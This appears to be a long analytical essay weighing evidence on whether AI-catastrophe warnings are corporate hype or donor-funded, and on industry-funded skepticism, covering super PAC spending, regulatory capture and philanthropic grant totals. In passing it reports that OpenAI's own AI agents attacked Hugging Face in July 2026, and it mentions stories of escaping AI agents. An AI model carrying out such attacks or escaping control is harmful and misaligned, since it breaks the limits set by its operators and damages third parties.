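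Johnston concluded that much of the activity came from a network of accounts with ties to the AI industry, the White House or political operatives. The network included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, and Alliance for the Future, an anti-regulation group that doesn't name its donors. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and by a few people on the left who think the warnings are industry hype. He accepts that many well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings, and that the public should be skeptical of any powerful interest group.

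Johnston wrote the article for Model Republic. Its publisher, The Midas Project, calls itself a watchdog and campaigns against AI companies, so he is a party to the dispute. We can't tell from his data whether anyone coordinated the attacks. Coxon's thread had 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote, so people who dislike AI safety advocates would have posted more that week even if nobody had organized them.

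A bigger problem is that he searched for attacks and then looked at who had made them, which can't show what share of all skepticism comes from people with industry ties. A similar search for alarmed posts would presumably find many accounts with ties to safety groups and their donors. Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz were also posting under their own names, which is ordinary political advocacy. The tobacco companies relied on readers not knowing that they were paying the professors.

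Attacks on motives can still create doubt about the risk, because a reader who learns that a rich movement funds the warnings may conclude there is nothing to worry about. Johnston replies by attacking motives too, writing that the accusation fits the accusers just as well.

Trump flatly denied the risk, posting that fears of AI "taking over the World" are "a HOAX". But a president doesn't need a sponsor to reach an enormous audience, as South Africa's Thabo Mbeki showed when he questioned the HIV drug AZT.

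### Influencers and hidden sponsors

An earlier Model Republic report, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, January 2026), pointed to suspicious similarities in posts that may have been paid for. In them, more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer, Brad Parscale and Ryan Fournier, opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips from going to China. No reply from these three to the accusation has been found.

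Shared wording is better evidence of coordination than shared timing, because people seldom arrive at the same phrases independently. It suggests that the influencers had a common source. It doesn't show whether someone was paying them, which is the question in Johnston's headline, because an activist can send out talking points for free. Even proof of payment would have limited relevance here, since people can oppose a ban on selling chips to China whatever they think about extinction.

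A few cases of companies paying for influence over the debate are better documented. Some child safety groups left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition when they realized that OpenAI was funding it, according to Transformer. OpenAI also bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, reportedly for more than $100 million. The show's staff now report to Lehane and help with OpenAI's marketing, which casts doubt on the show's promised editorial independence. The purchase was public, though, so viewers can take it into account.

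Both sides of the election fight have undisclosed donors. Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, that can run issue ads without disclosing its donors. Public First also takes anonymous money. If hidden donors are a sign of bad faith, they count against both sides.

### Has anyone paid to promote skeptical scientists?

In 2018 Baum noted that skeptics of superintelligence weren't running advertising campaigns. By 2026 AI investors were paying for a large one, but according to reports, the ads were about candidates, bureaucrats and competition with China. The reports don't mention any scientist saying that extinction fears are overblown.

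*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways companies influence or escape regulation, including lobbying, bribery, funding research and disregarding the law. It reports 249 instances of these tactics in 100 news articles.

The researchers took 25 of the articles from a collection that experts had compiled on capture. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The total of 249 is therefore a poor guide to how often companies use these tactics.

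The team also had trouble agreeing on what counted as a tactic. Two members read each article separately. They marked exactly the same tactics in 21 articles, some of the same tactics in 44, and none of the same in the remaining 35. They settled these differences by discussion and dropped any tactics they couldn't agree on. Birhane and colleagues don't claim that the tactics caused any change in the law.

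Eleven arguments recurred across 49 of the articles, and none of them was that AI can't cause a catastrophe. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that there is too much red tape (15). Others were that a country would fall behind its rivals, that rules were inconsistent, and that lawmakers didn't understand the technology.

Companies may still play down the danger. "Undermining risks" is one of the 27 tactics, although it covers any harm from AI. The list also includes "hyping technologies", so it covers companies that make AI sound more powerful than it is as well as those that make it sound safer. The Reuters articles are older than the super PACs, so they aren't evidence of what the donors to Leading the Future paid for.

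(Birhane and colleagues have funders of their own, including the MacArthur Foundation and a program of the Omidyar Group, and they want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Other researchers could recheck the labels they gave the Reuters articles.)

As with tobacco, the lack of a paper trail this early is little evidence against a secret effort to promote skeptical scientists. But large-scale promotion is hard to hide even when the payments are secret. If AI investors were doing anything on the scale of the tobacco companies' mass mailings, we would expect to see skeptical scientists in ads, or mailings full of their work. Paying for a scientist's travel or introducing her to reporters would be much harder to detect.

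On present evidence, the election money goes mainly to opposing regulation, and some of it has paid for attacks on motives. There is no good evidence that it goes to promoting scientists who doubt the risk.

### What the money bought

The filings of October 2026 were bad for Leading the Future. It reported no new donations for the previous quarter. Brockman had dropped a second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff, and a spokesman for Conway said that Conway regretted giving. According to Hashim and Irwin, the network and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million by then and had over $20 million left. (They write for Transformer, whose own reporting helped to stir up the protests at OpenAI.)

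| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wants | One light federal framework instead of state laws | Stricter regulation |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Winners among candidates it backed | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

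The spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its $54 million total for Leading the Future is hard to reconcile with the October figures. If the group had spent $28.4 million by mid-October and then used up its reserve of about $20 million, it would have spent roughly $48 million. The higher total probably includes money raised later or kinds of spending that the October total left out.

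The win rates, 85 percent against 59, are even less informative. Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway. Several of the riskier candidates it backed lost. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Public First also backed losing candidates, including several Republicans it supported through an affiliate, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

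Leading the Future's best-known success is the defeat of Bores in his June primary, after it spent about $8 million against him. But Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so the side with more AI money lost. The early attacks may even have helped Bores, who was little known, by making him famous. The winner, Micah Lasher, later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor and then supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose.

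The money didn't make AI popular, either. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. By the autumn, both networks had largely stopped backing general-election candidates directly. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis relayed by HR NEWS.

The fight over Brockman's donation also shows that people at the same company can take opposing sides, so knowing that a donor is senior at OpenAI doesn't tell us which side the money supports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Brockman, its president, later gave $25 million to a network that opposed the sponsor of a law to prevent AI catastrophes, while some OpenAI employees gave money to committees on the other side.

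Losing elections may not matter much to a group that wants to prevent legislation. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the vote that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", so 41 senators can stop it. But the network also wants Congress to override state AI laws, which would also take 60 votes. As long as neither side has 60 votes, companies avoid new federal rules but must still obey the laws of states such as New York and California.

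## Do AI companies profit from exaggerating the danger?

AI investors' election ads rarely mention extinction, but the chief executives of two frontier labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, now talk openly about catastrophe. In September 2026 they said the most advanced American models were dangerous enough to need regulation and independent testing before release. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) asked what they had to gain.

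Cigarette makers never suggested that their product might be deadlier than the evidence showed, and AlgorithmWatch says the nuclear industry also always played down the risk from its reactors. Critics of the labs think AI is different because companies can benefit from fear if it makes their product look powerful, distracts people from present harms, or leads to rules that shut out rivals. A company could gain in one of these ways while losing in another, and it could gain without planning to.

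### Does danger sell?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour applies it to extinction warnings in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He doesn't doubt that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger mean what they say, but he thinks the warnings make the labs' work look supremely important to investors and give the labs a reason to continue, namely that less scrupulous people would otherwise build the same thing. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, similarly argues that stories of escaping AI agents attract the press and impress investors, while the companies' harm to the environment is the greater threat. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

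Investment certainly grew after the warnings did. Serazio points out that an open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training more powerful models, came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. But the order of events doesn't show that the warnings brought in the money. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite figures showing that funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. They have a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT impressed investors and alarmed other people at about the same time. (One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter.)

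Serazio's research also counts somewhat against him. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Other ads show AI organizing book clubs and helping children write fan letters. So when the companies pay for a message, they make AI look friendly and useful. They might still want investors to hear something more frightening, but the best evidence for that would be an investor pitch that used extinction risk as a selling point, and none seems to have become public.

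Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, thinks the warnings are terrible marketing. They have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the labs must grow quickly to justify their valuations and prepare to go public. If this is marketing, he writes, "it's a massive failure". The first political reactions support him. Three days after Coxon resigned, Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that a growing number of lawmakers wanted new rules. Kahn's *Push for AI regulation mounts* (2026) reported that President Trump resisted a slowdown and lashed out at Anthropic, so the company had annoyed opponents of regulation too.

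Whether warnings pay depends on the size of two effects:

net gain = gain from looking powerful − (added chance of a pause × loss from a pause)

Axios reported that Anthropic's listing could value it at $2 trillion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warnings raise that value by 2 percent, or $40 billion, and that a forced pause would halve it, a loss of $1 trillion. The warnings would then be profitable only if they added less than 4 percentage points to the chance of a pause. Nobody knows how much the warnings really add to the value or how much a pause would reduce it, so Kantrowitz's argument is plausible but far from conclusive. His suggestion that the warnings could hurt the listings was also an untested prediction when he made it.

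A person who gives a warning can also have different interests from the company. Kantrowitz says whistleblowers can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that oppose the labs, but that this doesn't invalidate their warnings. Seymour describes Hubinger's statement as officially sanctioned, but Axios reports that many observers saw it as a "nightmare communications gaffe", while others saw it as calculated marketing.

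The evidence better supports a more modest charge, that the labs made use of a warning they hadn't planned. Associated Press reports that the companies saw Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders when they needed new capital. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times (*If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030*, 2026) that the warnings might be a marketing strategy for some people, "at least in part", and that the public should be wary of companies that sell risk management while making the risks worse. A company can profit from a reputation for caution even if it describes the danger accurately.

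### Does extinction distract from present harms?

AlgorithmWatch bases its version of the distraction charge on the history of the AI Act, a European Union law. In early 2023 politicians were negotiating the Act and discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Official papers from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 had listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. The open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, came next, followed by the extinction statement in May 2023. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement's words and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. AlgorithmWatch compares this to 2013, when, it says, Musk promoted an imaginary transport system called the hyperloop to stop a planned high-speed railway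 in California.

Its author, Nicolas Kayser-Bril, thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked and used it than that they made a secret agreement. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and argues that the industry has set the terms of the whole debate. He writes that Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. The public therefore assumes that the people who build AI know best how dangerous it is. If Ball is right, the executives are sincere, but the public gives their opinions too much weight.

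Kayser-Bril also considers it duplicitous that none of the executives who signed the open letter stopped work. But a company might want everyone to stop and still not want to stop alone, because its competitors could overtake it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this a collective action problem in KMUW's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). David Sacks, the Trump adviser, replies that a worried company doesn't need anyone's permission to slow down. Clark said that Anthropic had slowed down several times, but he didn't say what it had slowed, when or for how long, so outsiders can't check his claim. OpenAI's recent pause in training its most advanced models is better evidence of real concern, because pausing costs money.

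Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the renewed talk of extinction was drawing attention away from existing dangers, such as military AI systems that help kill people. The same article lists hacking by AI agents among the subjects that the companies would rather avoid. That claim is hard to accept, because Clark used the biggest of those hacks, the attack on Hugging Face, as his main example of why people should worry.

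In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction headlines make people care less about present harms. In three experiments in 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain either read five news items about AI's extinction risk, its present harms or its benefits, or read nothing. They then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter.

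Those who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in the two experiments that measured this. They didn't rate it as less capable of causing present harms, and in one experiment they rated it as slightly more capable. Throughout, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold. The drop did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. That seems fair, but reading five headlines once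 may not have the same effect as months of news coverage. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could become more worried about all of them, whereas a legislature has to choose which to debate first.

The evidence on institutions is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues, who find the distraction argument largely unsupported, rely partly on a 2023 analysis that looked for signs of crowding out after extinction risk became big news that spring:

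- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The British AI summit that November was more of a warning sign, because three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with extinction or related dangers.
- **Searches.** When Google searches about extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most other topics showed no clear effect.
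- **Followers.** Leading critics of present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.
- **Money.** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023.

The analyst worked in AI governance and leaned toward the concerned side, but admitted that each of these signs was weak. ChatGPT had made every AI topic more popular, so the critics of present harms could have gained followers and grants, but fewer than they otherwise would have. The search figures adjust for general interest in AI, but only under a very simple model of what drives people's searches.

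More direct evidence comes from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes in 2024, as Swoboda and colleagues point out. The same year, he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. If fear of extinction were distracting policymakers from present problems, we would expect roughly the opposite.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, finds that the experiments are evidence against extinction talk distracting individual readers in any simple way, but don't settle whether it changes what governments and funders work on. All of these measurements predate September 2026, when the warnings reached a far larger audience.

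### Do the labs want rules that shut out rivals?

In October 2023 Andrew Ng told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which developers release for anyone to use and modify. ReadWrite's *Google Brain founder* reports that he called the idea of extinction "massively, colossally dumb" and feared that lobbyists would use it to win licensing rules that would crush innovation. But he wanted rules that would make large companies more transparent.

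Sacks has made a similar charge against Anthropic since 2025, when he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a proposed body that would test and approve models before release, which he said Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis supported. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licenses. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article, collects these remarks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Sacks has started his own AI super PAC, so he isn't neutral. He did call it legitimate to worry about a superintelligence beyond human control, but thought the labs had hyped the worry far beyond the evidence.

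Approval rules could favor large companies because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. If getting a model approved cost $20 million, to take an invented figure, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, while a startup with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it. A rule that exempts small companies would instead burden only the large ones. The specific rules a company lobbies for are therefore better evidence of its motives than its general statements about wanting regulation.

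The clearest test so far is Senate Bill 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill that Newsom vetoed. Journalist Garrison Lovely's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete, describes it as the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought it, even though OpenAI's chief executive had signed the extinction statement only a year earlier. OpenAI's opposition does not refute the capture charge, because it fits both a company that wants no regulation and one that wants only regulation that hurts its competitors. The bill was aimed at the largest models, and Newsom complained that it overlooked smaller ones, so a lab that wanted rules to hold back small rivals would have had little reason to support it.

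Anthropic's election spending is harder to explain as regulatory capture. Public First, the network it funds, backed Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. That law imposes duties on large AI companies, including Anthropic, and spares small startups. The duties could still hinder a rival big enough to be covered but too small to have a large legal department, or an open-source developer with a very large model. Advance approval of every model, as Sacks describes it, would be much more useful for capture, though the labs that release the most models would also spend the most time waiting for approval.

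Ng and Sacks predict that the labs will ask for strict laws, but AlgorithmWatch and Associated Press describe a different kind of capture, in which companies write weak or voluntary rules for themselves. If AlgorithmWatch is right, we would expect the labs to warn loudly about the danger, promise to police themselves and resist binding laws, which is close to what OpenAI did between 2023 and 2024. In September 2026 OpenAI's representatives were asking for independent auditors if the government wouldn't regulate. Their audits could provide real scrutiny or merely replace it, depending on who chooses the auditors and whether the auditors can stop a release.

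Even if AI companies succeeded in shaping regulation to their advantage, that wouldn't show that the danger was exaggerated. Nuclear licensing, for example, keeps out small firms and may well benefit established operators, but the risk of a meltdown is real.

### Too stupid to be a plot?

Alexander considers all three charges "clearly false", partly because outside experts share the worry and the executives voiced it before they had companies. If he is right about those two facts, the companies didn't invent the fear, but they could still amplify it, as the tobacco companies did with Clarence Cook Little's views on heredity. Alexander also argues that such a plot would be incredibly dumb. That doesn't show that nobody benefits, and Seymour and Serazio don't claim that anyone planned it.

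Alexander also quotes a story from the *New Yorker*. In 2017 Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei had hired at OpenAI, presented ideas for avoiding a catastrophic arms race between AI developers. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman couldn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept asking how to raise more money and "How do we win?" If Brockman had thought fear of catastrophe was good for business, he would presumably have been more interested. But this is one participant's memory, from a time when OpenAI had little to sell.

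Lovely reasoned that if extinction fears served the technology industry, its richest executives should be spreading them. When he wrote in December 2024, technology firms made up nine of the world's ten most valuable companies, and Musk was the only current leader of a big technology firm to have said explicitly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos thought it overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely also cites a book in which the journalist Cade Metz writes that Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

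This is strong evidence against an industry-wide plot to spread fear. It is much weaker evidence against Ng's charge, because rules that helped a few labs would hurt other companies, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if governments slowed AI down. So we would expect the industry to be split whether the labs are sincere or self-serving.

Sam Altman's statements are more useful evidence because they changed while he ran the same company. In late 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In a September 2024 blog post about AI, he didn't mention extinction, and the only drawback he named was disruption to jobs. Lovely thinks that growing companies talk less about disaster because they face more pressure from investors and regulators. In April 2026 OpenAI's Chris Lehane was still blaming "doomers", this time for a firebomb thrown at Altman's home, according to the Philadelphia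 Inquirer. If OpenAI used fear to sell its products, it would be odd for the company to stop doing so during these years. Altman returned to alarming language in September 2026, shortly before a possible stock market listing but also two months after OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the timing could fit either a commercial motive or real concern.

A company that exaggerates should sound more frightened in public than in private. The few reports from inside the labs, including Coxon's, suggest the opposite. One lab employee told Lovely that they had discussed the subject privately with nearly everyone who mattered, and that "usually it's quite a genuine concern". Both accounts come from insiders, and nobody outside has seen what the labs tell their boards. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that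 the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was demonstrably false, although he allowed that the chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

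## Does philanthropic money amplify fear of AI catastrophe?

Rich organizations other than companies also try to shape opinion about AI. In November 2025 the Trump adviser David Sacks wrote on X that public distrust of AI wasn't organic and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

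Published grant records show that donors fund many of the groups that issue warnings. But even if donors had invented the fear of extinction, that wouldn't explain most of the distrust, since the people in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried more about present harms.

### What the donors pay for

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder. Its main donors, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had given away more than $4 billion by late 2025, including over $600 million that fiscal year, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The largest share went to global health work such as malaria prevention and clean water. Tuna compares AI with nuclear power, which she says the United States regulated almost out of existence after early accidents. She says more thoughtful rules at the start could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation.

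Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists efforts to restrict AI among his priorities. The fund asks outsiders to recommend grants. One of them, the blogger Zvi (2025), writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had no time to seriously investigate every exciting application and had to rely on heuristics. Relying on heuristics presumably helps applicants whom the recommenders already know.

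The other two well-known funders are the Future of Life Institute, which both campaigns and makes grants, and the FTX Future Fund, which Bankman-Fried financed until his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022.

Much of the money goes to research. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a $36 million grant from Coefficient to Redwood Research, one of the two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. In *Funders*, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists about $34.6 million from Coefficient between March 2025 and October 2026. An older list, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, includes $5.16 million for the Center for AI Safety in November 2022, six months before the center published the extinction statement. Helping to fund the organization behind the statement isn't the same as paying Hinton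 or Bengio to sign it.

Other money pays for publicity. TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarizes a Washington Post investigation of the Future of Life Institute, the British nonprofit ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation, which work with online influencers to spread warnings about superintelligence. Two advocacy groups use a joint website, AIGSI × AISGF, to promote a chatbot that argues AI might kill everyone. Users rate from 0 to 10 how far it changed their minds, and the groups report an average of nearly 5. People who click on an ad for the chatbot and keep talking to it may be easier to persuade than most.

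This is amplification in the ordinary sense. The groups are largely open about what they want people to believe, but a viewer may not know who is paying an influencer.

### How much money is it?

A map that Weiss-Blatt published on October 17, 2026, puts the total at $2.879 billion, about 71 percent of it from Coefficient Giving. Her totals have risen quickly, and the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, has published a much larger one.

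| Count | Total | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weiss-Blatt, 2023 | $0.5 billion | Funding from effective altruism since 2014 |
| Weiss-Blatt, revised | $1.1 billion or $1.5 billion | Two earlier totals, each with the Future of Life Institute's $665 million added |
| Weiss-Blatt, October 2026 | $2.879 billion | Past grants, transfers and projections |
| Bull Moose Project | $5.9 billion | All spending by a "network of donors" |

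The first figure comes from Techdirt's *2023*, and a post preserved in *Test Information Space* explains the revision. Almost all of the $665 million came from a single gift of cryptocurrency from Buterin. Because the institute had received this money but not necessarily spent it, the sum is better evidence of what the institute could do than of what it had done.

The 2026 map has a similar problem because it combines money donors have already given with money they may give later. It also includes transfers between organizations. If Coefficient gives $10 million to a fund that passes it on to a research group, a map that counts both payments will show $20 million of research support.

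Coefficient's 71 percent comes to about $2.04 billion. By late 2025, that would have been about half of everything Moskovitz and Tuna had ever given, which is hard to reconcile with global health getting the largest share. The total can't be mostly past grants unless they gave enormous sums to AI work in 2026. Weiss-Blatt's own earlier list has 36 groups receiving almost half a billion dollars from Coefficient. Wojick, who advises CFACT, a group best known for disputing climate science, cites that list approvingly in *Searching for Relevance, Cash, and the Means to Control All*. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*, a machine-compiled reference, lists only $336 million for AI safety since 2014.

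Those two counts are a quarter and a sixth of the map's figure. Both are probably too low by now, since Epoch alone received $22.7 million in October 2026, but projections and transfers seem likely to explain much of the gap. The map lists $216 million for Tallinn's fund, while Longterm Wiki lists $141 million. Weiss-Blatt did leave out about $868 million as uncertain, which someone who only wanted a big number would have included.

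Every grant in these totals also counts as money for spreading fear of AI catastrophe, even though one of Epoch's grants, for $2.74 million, pays for a public tracker of data centers.

The Bull Moose figure is much worse. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's use of it deceptive. The figure exceeds the couple's lifetime giving as of 2025, so it presumably includes a lot of money for causes like malaria. The same report attributes only $611 million, about a tenth, to political candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organizations. The Post also quoted the head of Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, with little indication that he was a party to the dispute.

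Donors have probably spent at least several hundred million dollars on work on AI catastrophe, and perhaps well over a billion. We can't tell from the totals whether the money changed anyone's mind.

### Fellows and reporters

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy's spokesman stressed that Horizon was a separate organization. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress's attention toward speculative catastrophes and away from present harms.

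Few congressional offices can afford an AI expert, so a donor who provides one for free can gain influence without giving any instructions, as long as most applicants share the donor's worries. But in December Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also supporting another group of AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

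The argument about journalism is similar. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism gives grants to reporters and places fellows in newsrooms such as the *Los Angeles Times*, NBC News and Bloomberg for up to two years. Two critics on the right have attacked it, Crozier (2026) in the *Washington Examiner* article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, and Dossier in the newsletter polemic *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*. According to Dossier, Tarbell pays more than $7,600 per article on average, and up to $20,000. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that Coefficient has given Tarbell $3.7 million in two direct grants, and that Tarbell acknowledges that most of its funding, as of 2025, comes from Coefficient.

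Tarbell answers that donors have no say in the reporting, that independent judges score the applications, that its staff don't see articles before publication, and that each article discloses the grant. Dossier makes a good point in reply, which is that a funder who can choose which reporters to pay doesn't have to edit their copy, and Tarbell's staff make the final decision when the judges disagree. Dossier also says Tarbell's website encourages pitches about "dangerous capabilities" and corporate wrongdoing. It concedes that no memo shows Tarbell giving reporters orders, but industrial selection could influence coverage without them.

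Dossier is less convincing when it suggests that the coverage serves Anthropic, in which Moskovitz has invested. Articles about corporate wrongdoing at AI companies are an odd way to help an AI company. To find out whether the grants tilt coverage, someone could compare funded articles with what the same reporters wrote before, or with pitches Tarbell rejected. No such comparison seems to exist. (The Tarbell Center also publishes Transformer, which covered the fight between the AI super PACs.)

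### The Stanford Review's timeline

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Its account begins with the attack on Hugging Face in July, continues with an open letter that 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed on July 28 and Jacob Coxon's resignation, and ends with Dario Amodei's September 12 essay calling for slower development.

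Much of the evidence is biographical. The Review lists who has had an Effective Altruism Forum account and since when, who worked where, and who dated or married whom. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the open letter organizational support. One of Guidelight's leaders is Page Hedley, the former OpenAI adviser, who later worked for a grantmaker that had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund.

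These links are real, but they are weak evidence of a plot. People who worry about AI catastrophe have passed through the same few organizations for over a decade, so we would expect connections like these even without any coordination. Some of the details are also wrong or exaggerated. The Review says that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but he is one of several co-founders, and Max Tegmark is its president.

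The timing of Coxon's posts is better evidence. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his thread went up. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet within 15 minutes three accounts had reposted him, including those of Encode's top lawyer, Nathan Calvin, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. That would be a strange coincidence if nobody had told them the thread was coming. So Coxon almost certainly planned a publicity launch, probably with some help.

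People who resign in protest often do this. It is compatible with his claim that the thread wasn't a marketing stunt, and it doesn't show that a donor paid for the thread. The Review's story also depends on an attack that OpenAI's own agents carried out, which activists could not have planned. Campaigners then used the attack to promote their cause, as environmental campaigners do after an oil spill. The Review concedes that the slowdown might reduce existential risk.

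### Moskovitz's shares and METR

A more specific charge concerns Anthropic's relationship with the evaluator METR. In his September essay, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators such as METR the same access as employees. Two days later Bass (2026), who writes a newsletter on Substack, posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances:

1. Moskovitz put Anthropic shares, now worth over $7.7 billion, into his foundation, Good Ventures, where they make up most of the portfolio.
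2. Good Ventures is the main funder of the groups around METR, so METR depends on Anthropic's success.
3. The same money pays for the Tarbell Center to spread fear, which creates demand for evaluators.

He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and asked Congress to investigate. The post had nearly six million views within days, and Yann LeCun reposted it, according to *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

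The first step is partly right. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and he and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes they wanted to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest and use any large return for philanthropy. In response to the controversy, Moskovitz said the shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient.

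The $7.7 billion is a maximum, though. Forbes estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8 percent of Anthropic, and in May 2026 investors valued the company at $965 billion:

0.008 × $965 billion ≈ $7.7 billion

Forbes had put the stake at only $500 million in November 2025. If it used Anthropic's September valuation of $183 billion, the stake was about 0.27 percent of the company, and the same share would have been worth about $2.6 billion in May. Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion in assets in its latest available tax filing, so even the maximum of $7.7 billion, added to those assets, would be somewhat under half of the portfolio.

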